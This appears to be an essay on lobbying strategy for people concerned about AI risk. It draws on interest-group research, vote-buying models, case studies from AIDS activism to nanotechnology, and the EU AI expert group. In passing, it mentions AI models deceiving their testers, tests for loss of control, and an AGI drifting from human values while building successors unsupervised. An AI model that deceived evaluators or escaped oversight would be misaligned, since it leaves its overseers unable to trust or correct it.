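Crepaz, Hanegraaff and Junk tested whether interest groups that lobbied earlier had more influence, using survey data on when groups in ten European democracies lobbied on Covid-19 policy. Timing was an important predictor of influence. But groups hardly affected by a policy could not benefit from moving early as affected groups could. The size of the advantage also varied with a group's staff resources. Crepaz, Hanegraaff and Junk had expected well-staffed groups to gain more, because preparing a position quickly takes people.

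The pandemic is well suited to this kind of test because it presented every organisation with a new set of issues at the same time. The data are still consistent with officials turning first to the groups they already trusted. Those groups would then have been both early and influential without one causing the other.

The data come from InterCov, a two-wave survey that Junk, Crepaz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding lobbying dynamics through survey research*. *Viral Lobbying* draws on the same project but covers eight political systems instead of ten. Its figures show which groups moved fast and which felt influential, but not whether moving fast made them influential. In 2020 the survey asked organisations to rate their own impact on pandemic decisions from 0 to 10. The estimates below hold other characteristics at their average, and those for speed cover only groups that lobbied.

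| Type of organisation | Chance of lobbying at the fastest pace | Self-rated impact (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected by the pandemic | 25% | 4.8 |
| Least affected | 7% | 2.4 |
| Many public affairs staff | 20% | 5.1 |
| Few public affairs staff | 12% | 2.7 |
| Business groups and firms | 18% | 4.0 |
| NGOs and citizen groups | 10% | 3.2 |

A small charity that speaks for people whom a policy hardly touches today would be in the weaker row of each pair.

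### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

InterCov asked organisations how badly the crisis had hit them compared with other stakeholders in their country. Members of an affected organisation can describe their losses to a minister. Future people may have more at stake in AI policy than anyone alive, but an organisation that represents them has no members who can describe such losses. Its staff and donors may lose little if a rule on testing AI models turns out weak, unless they expect severe harm within their lifetimes, as many of them now do.

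Affected groups may gain more from being early partly because they have information that officials need. Crepaz and colleagues also held group interviews with about 50 leaders of interest groups, who described how being affected helped them give officials valuable information. Advocates for future people can't survey the people they represent, but they can partly make up for this disadvantage by providing other information. For example, a researcher can show officials that a model deceives its testers, which the officials may have no other way of finding out.

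If officials respond mainly to pressure, such as companies threatening to close factories or professionals going on strike, technical knowledge is a poor substitute. Advocates for future people would then do better to find allies who are already harmed by the problem and want a similar rule.

*Viral Lobbying* offers some support for borrowing influence in this way. The most affected groups rated their own impact about twice as high as the least affected did, but policy in 2021 was no closer to their preferences than to those of the least affected. Crepaz and colleagues suggest that intense lobbying by the most affected groups may have benefited others too. For example, the travel industry's demands for large rescue packages may have raised expectations of support in retail. A less hopeful explanation is that the most affected groups overrated their own impact. Earlier research has found that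 lobbyists do this to some extent.

The interviews also suggest a risk in timing advocacy to policy windows. Some NGOs stopped their advocacy during the pandemic because they understood that their causes were not a priority. Advocates for future people are especially exposed to this risk, since officials can nearly always point to something more urgent.

### Who follows whom in Brussels

Even an early entrant that gets an issue moving may then be joined by groups it would rather not have involved. Berkhout and Hanegraaff's *Who leads the band?* examines lobby meetings with European Commissioners and their senior staff between 2014 and 2024. It uses a statistical method called vector autoregression to test whether a rise in one series, such as meetings with business groups, helps to predict a later rise in another, such as meetings with NGOs.

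Business lobbying led to more business lobbying. NGOs sometimes followed but hardly ever lobbied first. Berkhout and Hanegraaff think widening a dispute in Brussels doesn't help the weaker side, because the newcomers are mostly well-organised insiders, many of whom work for business. Political strategists often recommend widening disputes on the theory that newcomers will shift the balance in the weaker side's favour. If a safety organisation makes an obscure clause important, company lobbyists will probably soon outnumber it.

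The order of the meetings does not prove that one group's visit caused the next. A leaked draft could prompt all the visits, with the best-staffed offices arriving first. Meetings also do not amount to influence. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) compiles the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors and argues that business is, overall, less successful than citizen groups in EU policymaking, though it can protect its interests where there is little conflict among interest groups or where the European Parliament has a restricted role.

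The early work of an expert group often meets both those conditions, because few outsiders are paying attention and no parliament votes on the text. If Dür and colleagues are right, citizen groups may do better once a proposal has become a public fight than in the quiet early phase that advocates of early entry favor.

### The value of the last word

Moving last can also be an advantage. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two rivals competing for a legislature's votes. One makes its offers first, and the other always has a last chance to break up the winning coalition.

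Take a committee of nine members who don't care about the outcome and decide by majority. Lobby A makes offers first. Lobby B sees them, makes its own, and is willing to spend up to 12. If A buys $5+k$ votes, B can have the remaining $4-k$ for almost nothing and needs another $k+1$ to reach a majority of five. A must therefore pay each of its supporters $12/(k+1)$, so that any $k+1$ of them would cost B its whole 12. In total, A pays

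$$(5+k)\times\frac{12}{k+1}$$

| Votes A buys | Payment to each member | Total cost to A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.0 | 60.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 36.0 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 28.0 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 21.6 |

A bare majority is the most expensive coalition to defend, because B needs to win back only one member. Buying every member is cheapest, but A still has to spend 21.6 to hold off B, which would spend at most 12. If winning is worth only 20 to A, it does better to offer nothing, and B then wins at almost no cost. For a committee with an odd number of members $n$, the first mover must be willing to spend $2n/(n+1)$ times as much as its opponent. This ratio is 1.8 here and nearly 2 in a large parliament.

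In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), Groseclose and Snyder conceded an error in one of their earlier propositions, which they say an extra assumption repairs. The arithmetic for nine members does not rely on that proposition.

The voting rule makes a large difference. If the committee can adopt a clause only when all nine members agree, B can block it by winning back any one of them, so A has to pay each member 12, or 108 in total. Once the clause is in the text and only a unanimous vote can remove it, B would have to win over every member, and A can prevent that by spending 12. In a forum that works by consensus, a new clause is therefore very hard to secure against determined opposition but easy to defend afterwards. An early entrant does best by getting the clause adopted before any opponent notices it.

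Groseclose and Snyder also assume that lobbies compete over a proposal someone else has written. Schneider's *The Larger the Better?* instead assumes that the proposer anticipates the lobbying when choosing the text, and shows that the advantage of moving second can then become a disadvantage.

A small change to the example suggests why drafting matters so much, though this version is not Schneider's own model. Suppose A can soften the clause before the vote, so that B would spend only 4 to defeat it. Buying all nine votes would then cost A 7.2 instead of 21.6. A gives up part of what it wanted but can afford to defend the rest, an option that isn't open to someone who arrives when the text is final.

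A lobby does not always get what it wants when a sympathetic official drafts the proposal. In Schneider's model, a proposer who leans towards one lobby may respond to that lobby's growth by proposing something closer to what the other side wants. The published version, *Interest-group size and legislative lobbying* (Schneider 2014), identifies size thresholds beyond which a lobby harms itself by growing. Recruiting more supporters may therefore not always help a community that has sympathetic officials.

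### When an early compromise has no defenders

Governments often invite opposing groups into early talks, hoping they will support the result. Boerner (2005), in *Having Everyone in the Boat May Sink it*, shows how this can backfire. In the first stage of her model, either the government chooses a policy alone, or two lobbies with opposite aims negotiate one and settle on the midpoint between their positions. In the second stage, both lobbies press the government to put more or less effort into carrying out the policy.

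In Boerner's model, each of two lobbies values its own favourite policy at 1, its rival's at 0, and the compromise midway between them at $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below one half, the lobbies' combined support is lower for the compromise than for any other policy between their positions, including the one the government would have picked alone. They then lobby less for implementing the compromise, or more against it, than if nobody had consulted them. If $\lambda$ is above one half, early talks increase support.

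For example, suppose the two lobbies' favourite policies are at 0 and 1, and the government on its own would choose 0.2. If a lobby values a policy at $(1-d)^2$, where $d$ is the policy's distance from its favourite, the midpoint is worth 0.25 to each lobby, or 0.50 in total. The government's choice is worth 0.64 to the nearer lobby and 0.04 to the other, or 0.68 in total, so the lobbies' combined support is higher when one of them is close to its favourite. But if a lobby values a policy at $1-d^2$, the midpoint is worth 1.50 in total and the government's choice only 1.32, so consulting both sides is worthwhile.

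Boerner's motivating case was the German *Bündnis für Arbeit* (alliance for employment), in which the government asked employers and employees to negotiate social security reforms while critics accused it of doing too little. The case illustrates the model but doesn't test it, and Germany's slow reforms could have had other causes.

Much therefore depends on the value of a partial safety rule. A transparency duty that covers half of what advocates wanted may well be worth at least half as much to them. But a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe could be nearly worthless if it exempts the one developer most likely to cause it. Companies might also dislike the weakened rule almost as much as a complete one, if most of their costs come from having to comply at all. For such a rule, advocates may do better to let an official write a clear proposal and then support it from outside. They would be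 betting that the official's choice will be closer to their position than to the companies'.

### How advisory bodies differ

Nearly all of this research concerns organisations that choose when to start lobbying. Members of an expert group join when officials appoint them, and most applicants never get in. The findings on timing therefore apply better to outsiders who approach a body than to its members. For outsiders, acting early means approaching the body before its members have drafted anything, which could still be months after the first meeting.

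The results on Covid-19 also come from an unusually hurried period. Rasmussen, who studies lobbying, describes how governments cancelled open hearings at the start of the pandemic or gave people much less time to respond. This made the first week an especially good time to contact a ministry. The advantage of being first is probably smaller with the UN's scientific panel. Its members serve for three years, so evidence that arrives six months late can still be included in a report.

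Vote-buying models fit even less well, because experts hold views of their own and few would trade them. Money paid to one member is not available for another, but a good argument or a striking test result can convince all nine members with little more effort than convincing one. Moving first therefore takes fewer resources than in Groseclose and Snyder's model, at least while the argument survives scrutiny. A late entrant may have newer evidence, which could matter more than speaking first in a field that moves as fast as AI.

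Advisory bodies also rarely make the final decision. Baumgartner and colleagues mention that American presidents often put interest-group representatives on advisory commissions that lend legitimacy to the president's own positions. A member of such a commission may change its report without changing the policy. The official who decides what to use from the report acts after the members do, and so does anyone who lobbies that official.

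## Groups that entered late in other policy fields

After an expert group has reported, officials can disregard its members, but they can also listen to people who had no part in its work. In several fields, outsiders have reopened rules that looked settled. AIDS activists changed how the United States tests drugs, small island states changed the world's temperature goal, and health campaigners changed how governments read a patent treaty. Scientists who had failed to bring nuclear weapons under international control later helped to limit missile defences. By contrast, the engineer Eric Drexler warned about nanotechnology long before the US government had a programme for it, but the programme still left out his main concern.

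### AIDS activists and drug trials

American drug testing already had firm rules when doctors first recognised AIDS in 1981. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, expected evidence from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a new drug or a comparison treatment. *AIDS and Objectivity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that such trials were almost unknown before the Second World War but had quickly become the gold standard. The FDA approved AZT, the first drug against the virus that causes AIDS, in early 1987.

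*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein 1995) describes the "treatment activists" who challenged this system, most of whom had no scientific training. They first attacked the FDA for keeping experimental drugs from dying people, and some ran buyers' clubs that imported unproven treatments. By the late 1980s they had realised that faster approval would achieve little if there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials. Demonstrations at FDA headquarters in 1988 and at the NIH in 1990 each drew more than 1,000 people.

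The protests made officials listen, but they were a poor way to criticise the design of a clinical trial. Mark Harrington, who had been writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members of ACT UP, the best-known protest group. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but Richman later considered Harrington an important contributor.

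Besides learning the science, the activists Epstein describes took sides in disputes that scientists were already having. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor, had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients to get a clean result, with "pragmatic" ones, which accept the messiness of ordinary medicine. The activists backed pragmatic trials and so gained allies among doctors and statisticians. They also combined moral and technical arguments. Trials had mostly enrolled white middle-class men, and activists argued that including other groups would be fairer and would show whether a drug worked for all the people likely to take it.

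Terry Sutton had an infection that was destroying his sight, but he could not join a trial of a drug that might have helped because he had already taken another drug. Activists pointed out that such rules led some patients to delay treatment and others to lie about their history, which made the data less clean.

Activists also claimed to speak for patients, which gave them leverage. Trials needed patients to enrol and follow instructions, so researchers had a practical reason to negotiate with anyone who could influence those patients.

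Activists won voting seats on the NIH committees that oversee AIDS drug development, and a place at FDA advisory meetings. Researchers broadened the entry criteria for trials and let participants take other medicines. Approval also became faster. In October 1988, days after the demonstration at its headquarters, the FDA issued rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases. In December 1992 it adopted accelerated approval, which allows a drug to be sold based on an early sign of benefit, such as a rise in immune cells, before anyone has proved that patients live longer. The activists were not solely responsible for faster approval, since drug companies and officials who favoured deregulation wanted it for their own reasons.

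Randomised trials remained in use, and as hope of a quick cure faded, some leading activists came to favour stricter ones because they wanted firm evidence about which drugs worked. Others accused them of losing touch with patients, and activist organisations in several cities split. Epstein finds little or no evidence that officials co-opted the insiders in any fundamental sense, but he describes a new divide between "lay expert" activists and the rest.

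### Small islands and the 1.5°C goal

Small island states formed an alliance in 1990, before governments had agreed the first climate treaty, but they were late to the debate over how much warming to allow. European Union ministers had adopted a limit of 2°C in 1996, and the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial countries, endorsed it in July 2009. By then the island states were asking for a limit of 1.5°C, because a rise of 2°C could eventually leave low-lying atolls uninhabitable.

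They lost at the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, where the leaders of the largest economies settled on 2°C. But the last paragraph of the Copenhagen Accord called for an assessment by 2015 that would consider a stronger goal, and it mentioned 1.5°C. In Cancún a year later, governments formally adopted the 2°C goal, but they mentioned 1.5°C again and scheduled a review for 2013 to 2015 of whether 2°C was adequate.

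For the review, governments set up a "structured expert dialogue" in which delegates questioned more than 70 experts over two years. The final report, in May 2015, concluded that 2°C was inadequate as a safe limit and that less warming would be preferable, though it described the science on 1.5°C as less robust. The islands now had an official finding that supported their position, although Saudi Arabia resisted turning it into a decision.

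The finding still needed political support. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a "High Ambition Coalition" that grew to include the European Union and the United States. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In return, the islands accepted a US demand that the accompanying decision rule out using the agreement's article on climate damage as a basis for liability or compensation.

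National pledges did not match the new goal. In Paris, governments had asked for a scientific report on 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published it in 2018 and found that, to meet the goal, carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. Emissions kept rising, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, although a single year does not breach the goal, which refers to a longer average. Many governments have since set targets of net-zero emissions around 2050, close to the date in the 2018 report, so the wording did influence policy, though much less than the islands needed.

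### Patents and access to medicines

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must follow the TRIPS agreement, which governments signed in 1994 after heavy lobbying by pharmaceutical and other companies. It requires patents of at least 20 years on inventions, including medicines. Many developing countries had not allowed patents on medicines before, and India had built a large industry making cheap copies of them. TRIPS lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows someone else to make a patented product without the owner's consent. But production under the licence has to be mainly for the domestic market, so a country with no drug factories gained little from this right.

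Health campaigners took up the issue in earnest only after the signing. In 1998 a group of pharmaceutical companies sued to block a South African law that would make medicines cheaper. The companies expected a dispute about property, but campaigners such as South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières turned it into one about people dying of AIDS. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the charity a year's treatment for $350 per patient, when patented drugs cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. The companies dropped their case in April.

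African governments then asked the WTO's TRIPS council for a special session on medicines, which it held that June. In October, after anthrax letters killed people in the United States, American and Canadian officials threatened to override the patent on an antibiotic. That weakened their objections to poorer countries doing the same.

At Doha in November 2001, trade ministers declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health. They confirmed that each government could decide on what grounds to issue compulsory licences, and gave the poorest countries until 2016 to introduce patents on medicines. They did not amend the treaty, and they asked negotiators to find a solution by the end of 2002 for countries that had no factories to make medicines.

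The United States blocked a deal that December because it wanted to restrict the list of diseases. In August 2003, governments adopted a mechanism that lets a country produce medicines for export under a compulsory licence. Both sides must first notify the WTO, and the exporter may produce only the exact quantity the importer requested, with special packaging or colouring. The mechanism had one completed use in its first two decades, when the Canadian company Apotex sent an HIV medicine to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009.

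HIV treatment still became much cheaper. Generic competition and new money from donors probably caused most of the price drop, although the declaration made it politically safer for countries such as Thailand and Brazil to issue licences. Meanwhile, the campaigners' opponents also changed venue, with the United States seeking stricter patent rules in bilateral trade agreements.

### Scientists and missile defence

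Attempts to establish international control of nuclear weapons failed in 1946 despite early and expert advice. Scientists and strategists who were still concerned about the arms race regrouped in the 1950s. Many of them had experience building the weapons. They stopped trying to put all nuclear technology under an international authority and settled on more limited aims, including restricting defences against ballistic missiles.

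Both sides may be safer if neither can defend itself against missiles. If one side can shoot down some missiles, the other has a reason to build more. In a crisis, the defended side might also be tempted to attack first, hoping to destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and intercept the rest. This reasoning can sound perverse, because a defence seems harmless. When American leaders put it to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, he replied that defence was moral and offence immoral.

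Adler's 1992 article *The emergence of cooperation* traces how the idea spread. Adler calls the American group an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about causes. In his account, the group developed its theories in the United States, and the US government chose them as the basis for negotiations. The theories then spread to the Soviet Union. Some members advised presidents, and others met Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957.

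Opponents of American missile defence faced a programme that already had money and supporters. The Johnson administration announced a limited missile defence in 1967, and the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* explaining how cheap decoys could defeat the American system. People in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected because the army wanted to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the programme.

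Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, each superpower could defend only two sites, a limit they cut to one in 1974. The treaty did not stop either side from adding thousands of warheads to its offensive missiles. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, notes that enough goodwill survived the withdrawal for the two governments to agree quickly on deep cuts in warheads that year. This is some evidence against the theory that restraint on offensive weapons depends on limiting defences, though relations between the two countries were unusually good at the time.

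How much credit the scientists deserve is disputed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes the treaty to a coalition in which some members wanted disarmament, some wanted stability and some wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. The treaty's supporters managed to satisfy all three groups. If so, the scientists' theory appealed to only part of the coalition, and the rest would have needed other reasons to support the treaty. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can adopt an idea from experts for reasons the experts would reject.

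Adler's most useful observation for people concerned about future harm is that leaders listened to theorists because nobody had fought a nuclear war between two armed powers. Without experience to consult, leaders based their expectations on abstract models, which gave the people who made the models unusual influence.

### Nanotechnology and the warning that came early

Drexler was very early to nanotechnology. A Japanese engineer seems to have first used the word in 1974, but Drexler brought it to the public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He applied it to devices he called molecular assemblers, which would build objects by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. He promised pollution-free manufacturing and warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth.

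The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and most of the money went to chemistry and materials science. Drexler told Salon (2003) that political leaders had his concept in mind when they created the programme. In a comment in The New Atlantis, a reader disputes the story that chemists later hijacked a programme built on his vision. Either way, the researchers and companies who received the money had little reason to want their field associated with runaway machines.

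Schummer notes in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology* that the programme funded work on ethics and society from the beginning. Officials did not refuse to discuss risk, but the programme lacked any serious study of the technology that worried Drexler.

Congress nearly required such a study in 2003. An early version of the bill that gave the programme a legal basis ordered an assessment of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible, with a timetable and research agenda. The New Atlantis reports that the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove this provision, as one of the Alliance's own officials admitted. The bill's drafters changed a couple of words, and the final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. Chemists had already achieved this, so the study no longer served its original purpose.

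That December, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed the four letters exchanged by Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley had argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers and guided molecules mechanically, somewhat as enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon, and asked what chemistry would replace them. Drexler described tiny factories with conveyors and computer control, and Smalley objected that simply pushing molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction.

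Drexler and Smalley never agreed on what question they were debating. Smalley ended by describing essays by Houston schoolchildren, many of them frightened of self-replicating robots, and told Drexler that he and those around him had "scared our children". According to Baum, Smalley believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler had tried to address this concern by arguing that the dangers made vigorous American research more urgent. Kaplan and Radin (2011) treat the debate as part of a struggle over whose research counts as nanotechnology and who may speak for the field, with consequences for funding and law.

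The Act still required the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, to review the programme every three years. *Molecular manufacturing back on the table* (Keiper, 2005) describes the first workshop for that review. Two government officials urged the committee to keep to a few narrow subjects. Its members refused, and one said that if they did not look at molecular manufacturing "we can all go home". The committee heard from Drexler the next day.

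The resulting National Research Council report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), therefore considered the question that Congress had dropped. According to an extract in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee thought the reliability of molecular manufacturing systems was very hard to predict and recommended experiments to test the theory. Foresight, which Drexler co-founded, presented this as encouragement, but no large federal effort to build assemblers followed.

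Much of the story about the lost study comes from Drexler's sympathisers, including Keiper, who was managing editor of *The New Atlantis*. The scientific mainstream may well have been right about Drexler's machines. MIT Technology Review reported that few experimenters accepted the idea of mechanical assemblers, though some credited him with raising interest in the field. Nobody has since built an assembler of the kind he described. In a list of research ideas compiled by Anderljung and Carlier, Ben Garfinkel asks whether it was reasonable, given the evidence at the time, to fear extinction from nanotechnology, and whether people worried about AI have made similar mistakes.

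Drexler also handled expert opposition differently from the AIDS activists, who found allies among the researchers they criticised. He mostly asked politicians to overrule the experts who opposed him. He had a doctorate in the subject and published technical work, but he wrote in a letter to the US president that policymakers "need not defer to the judgment of narrow technical experts" on the main issue.

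### Comparing the cases

| Case | Crisis | Expertise | Allies | Review clause | Change of venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS drug trials | A deadly epidemic among the activists' own communities | Self-taught, later respected by researchers | Doctors, statisticians, advocates of deregulation | None that mattered | From the FDA to the NIH trials |
| 1.5°C goal | Slow sea-level rise, no single trigger | Scientists heard in an official dialogue | Other vulnerable countries, then the EU and US | Yes, and it named 1.5°C | None |
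| Access to medicines | AIDS in Africa, then anthrax in the US | Doctors and patent specialists | African governments, Brazil, India, generic manufacturers | In the treaty, but not the main route | From national courts to the WTO |
| Missile defence | An arms race, but no nuclear war | Leading physicists and strategists | Officials, senators, residents near the sites | None beforehand; the treaty had five-yearly reviews | From the UN to presidential advisers and the Senate |
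| Nanotechnology | None | Disputed by leading chemists | A few legislators and writers | Yes, every three years | From Congress to the National Research Council |

A crisis helped in the AIDS and medicines cases, but the islands and the missile-defence scientists succeeded without a single decisive event. Most groups also changed venue, though this did little for Drexler. The clearest difference between him and the others is that he had no powerful allies and leading experts in neighbouring fields rejected his claims. With only one failure among the five cases, it is impossible to tell which of these mattered more.

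### Review clauses as a way back in

Some of Kingdon's policy windows open without warning, while others open on a schedule, such as when a law is due for renewal. A review clause creates a scheduled window, so the losing side knows when the subject will come up again and can spend the years before then gathering evidence and allies. Such a clause may also be fairly easy to obtain, because a majority that has just won gives up nothing immediately by agreeing to review the decision in five years, and politicians tend to discount problems their successors will face.

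The climate review the islands secured was unusually strong because governments did more than set a date. They wrote the rival target into the clause, arranged for experts to testify about it, and timed the review to end as they negotiated a new treaty. Under a general promise to "assess progress", they could easily have discussed emissions reporting for two years without reconsidering the goal. Likewise, the UN General Assembly's chance to reconsider its AI panel from September 2027 would be more useful to people worried about military AI if governments agreed beforehand to discuss why the panel is not allowed to study it.

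In the nanotechnology case, the industry group weakened the question but failed to prevent the review, and independent members then interpreted their task broadly. This suggests that who carries out a review matters as well as what it covers. But the National Research Council could only advise, and its report did not redirect the money.

TRIPS requires regular reviews of how governments carry it out, but African governments achieved more by requesting a special session when public attention was high than they would have by waiting for a scheduled review. Reviews every five years could not protect the ABM Treaty, because a separate clause allowed either side to leave with six months' notice.

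### The problem of choosing successes

People remember the AIDS activists and the island states because they achieved something. Historians seldom write about groups that arrived late and achieved nothing, so a collection of famous cases makes late entry look more promising than it is. The missile-defence case has also circulated because the scientists succeeded. An Effective Altruism Forum post on *The Emergence of Cooperation* recommends Adler's article as evidence that communities of experts can greatly influence powerful institutions, and describes the scientists as similar in many ways to effective altruists.

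Successes alone cannot show which tactics work. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of late groups succeed and that every successful group had mastered the technical subject. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success for a group with that expertise is

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{expertise}) = \frac{1 \times 0.05}{P(\text{expertise})}$$

Suppose 5% of late groups succeed, and all of those have the expertise. If only one late group in ten has it, half of the groups with the expertise succeed. If every late group has it, the success rate is only 5%, and the expertise doesn't help predict which ones succeed. The famous cases would look the same either way, so only a count of the failures could distinguish the two possibilities.

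Epstein contrasts the AIDS movement with cancer activists of the 1970s, many of whom campaigned for laetrile, a substance derived from apricot kernels. They too had dying patients and a dispute with the FDA. They turned to the states, and more than 20 legalised the drug. But a clinical trial published in 1982 found no benefit, and the FDA never approved it. The campaign is a useful warning because the activists' tactics had little to do with its failure. They were wrong about the drug, and their victories in the states probably did harm.

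A better test would compare late groups that narrowly won with similar groups that narrowly lost, as Freitas-Groff did with referendums. Nobody seems to have done this for technology policy, and close contests over a committee's mandate are much harder to identify than close votes.

### What carries over to future harm

The AIDS, climate and patent campaigns drew moral force from dying patients, islands threatened by rising seas, and governments that could not afford medicines. That force is difficult to reproduce on behalf of people who do not exist yet. The campaigners also had leverage because they could withhold their cooperation. Patients could refuse to enrol in trials. The islands and the African governments were members of bodies that work by consensus, so larger countries needed them to agree, or at least not to object. Advocates for future people have no votes in the UN. Researchers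 who test AI models could refuse to work with a company they distrust, but the company could probably find others.

The missile-defence scientists are a closer precedent. They were worried about a catastrophe that had not happened, and they had no victims to present. Instead, they had a theory of how the catastrophe might come about, a limited request that followed from it, and access to the few officials who could act. They also had help from people with a more immediate grievance, the suburban residents who did not want missiles next door. Equivalents of all four are available to people worried about advanced AI.

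But the scientists had an advantage that AI researchers lack. Two governments made nearly all the relevant decisions, and satellites could detect large radars and missile sites. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report on nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, Vermeer (2024) thinks a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that people can monitor. For dangerous AI that is widely accessible, he draws on the example of genetic engineering instead. The precedent therefore fits the largest AI developers, whose data centres are easy to spot, better than it fits small groups adapting downloaded models.

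Nanotechnology is the closest match in subject, and people who worry about AI should take it seriously. A community with some of the same members feared a technology that could copy itself and escape control, and the feared machines did not appear. The main difference today is that AI researchers can test for deception or loss of control in systems that companies already sell, whereas Drexler had calculations and designs but no demonstration when critics asked for one. Prominent AI scientists also share the concern, which makes it harder to dismiss the people who raise it as outsiders. However, the behaviour researchers can measure does not prove that the worst outcomes they describe will follow.

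The AIDS activists' most transferable tactic may be joining disputes that experts are already having, since this doesn't require a constituency. Someone concerned about future systems could, for example, support engineers who think current tests of AI models are too easy to pass. Copying the activists' claim to represent others is riskier. One activist, looking back, told Epstein that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. Patients who disagreed with her could at least say so, but future people cannot correct anyone who speaks in their name, so officials have good reason to ask for other evidence.

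## Working inside expert advisory groups

Officials who want evidence about severe risks can appoint someone who worries about them. The European Commission did so in June 2018, when it gave Jaan Tallinn one of the 52 seats on its High-Level Expert Group on AI. But the group's April 2019 ethics guidelines mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could learn any intellectual task a person can, only in a footnote, which added that many members thought such risks unrealistic. Later groups have discussed similar risks in the main text of their reports, but they also had different members, different ways of handling disagreement, and far more capable AI systems to examine.

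### From mandate to draft

A concern that few members share can enter an advisory group's text, or drop out of it, at several stages. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the EU group for the Commission, describes these stages in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Officials had told members to consider long time scales, but the group's mandate was to write practical, voluntary guidelines for people who build and use AI. This favoured problems that a company could act on at once, such as bias in training data, over risks from machines that nobody knows how to build.

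The group's members were appointed next. In slides on the European Parliament's website, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, counted 23 people from companies, 19 academics and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also count lobbying associations as industry, which brings the industry total to 26, or half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

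Background papers can introduce a concern before drafting starts. At the first meeting, a representative of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, another body that advises the Commission, presented its statement on AI, which became the experts' first theoretical source. Despite this input, the ethics group's chair, Christiane Woopen, expressed "serious concerns" about the early work on AI ethics in a letter the Commission published in February 2019, according to Research Professional News' *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (2019).

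Whoever drafts a passage first has an advantage, because others must then argue for changing it. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer for the retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops they proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

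The red lines were dropped before the public could comment on them. A leaked early draft had a section on applications that should not happen in the EU, but the published draft listed "critical concerns" instead, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. Anyone who first read the text during the consultation would not have known there had been a stronger version to defend.

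The consultation ran for six weeks and drew more than 500 comments. The group had asked for views on its passage about longer-term risks, but Smuha reports that the comments on AGI were divided in much the same way as the members. Each side could therefore cite outside support, and the members still had to decide.

### What happened to the longer-term concerns

AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed five critical concerns. Four resembled Metzinger and Bergmann's red lines, and the fifth was "potential longer-term concerns". The members had not agreed on any part of the list, but they called only the fifth item "highly controversial".

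The group wrote that all existing AI was specialised and that the scenarios it was considering still seemed to belong to the very distant future. It argued that although these scenarios might be very unlikely, some could cause very great harm, so it made sense to monitor them and fund research to reduce the uncertainty.

The draft gave three examples, which have little in common:

- Artificial consciousness could create large amounts of suffering in machines, and some future systems might need rights of their own. Laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build it.
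- Artificial moral agents, which would make moral judgments and act on them, could make it harder to hold people responsible.
- An AGI that designs more powerful successors without supervision might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

Combining the three probably made the passage harder to defend. A member who took loss of control seriously could still think that conscious machines had no place in a guide for software developers. Smuha writes that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks. But they argued until the last hour of the last meeting about whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks.

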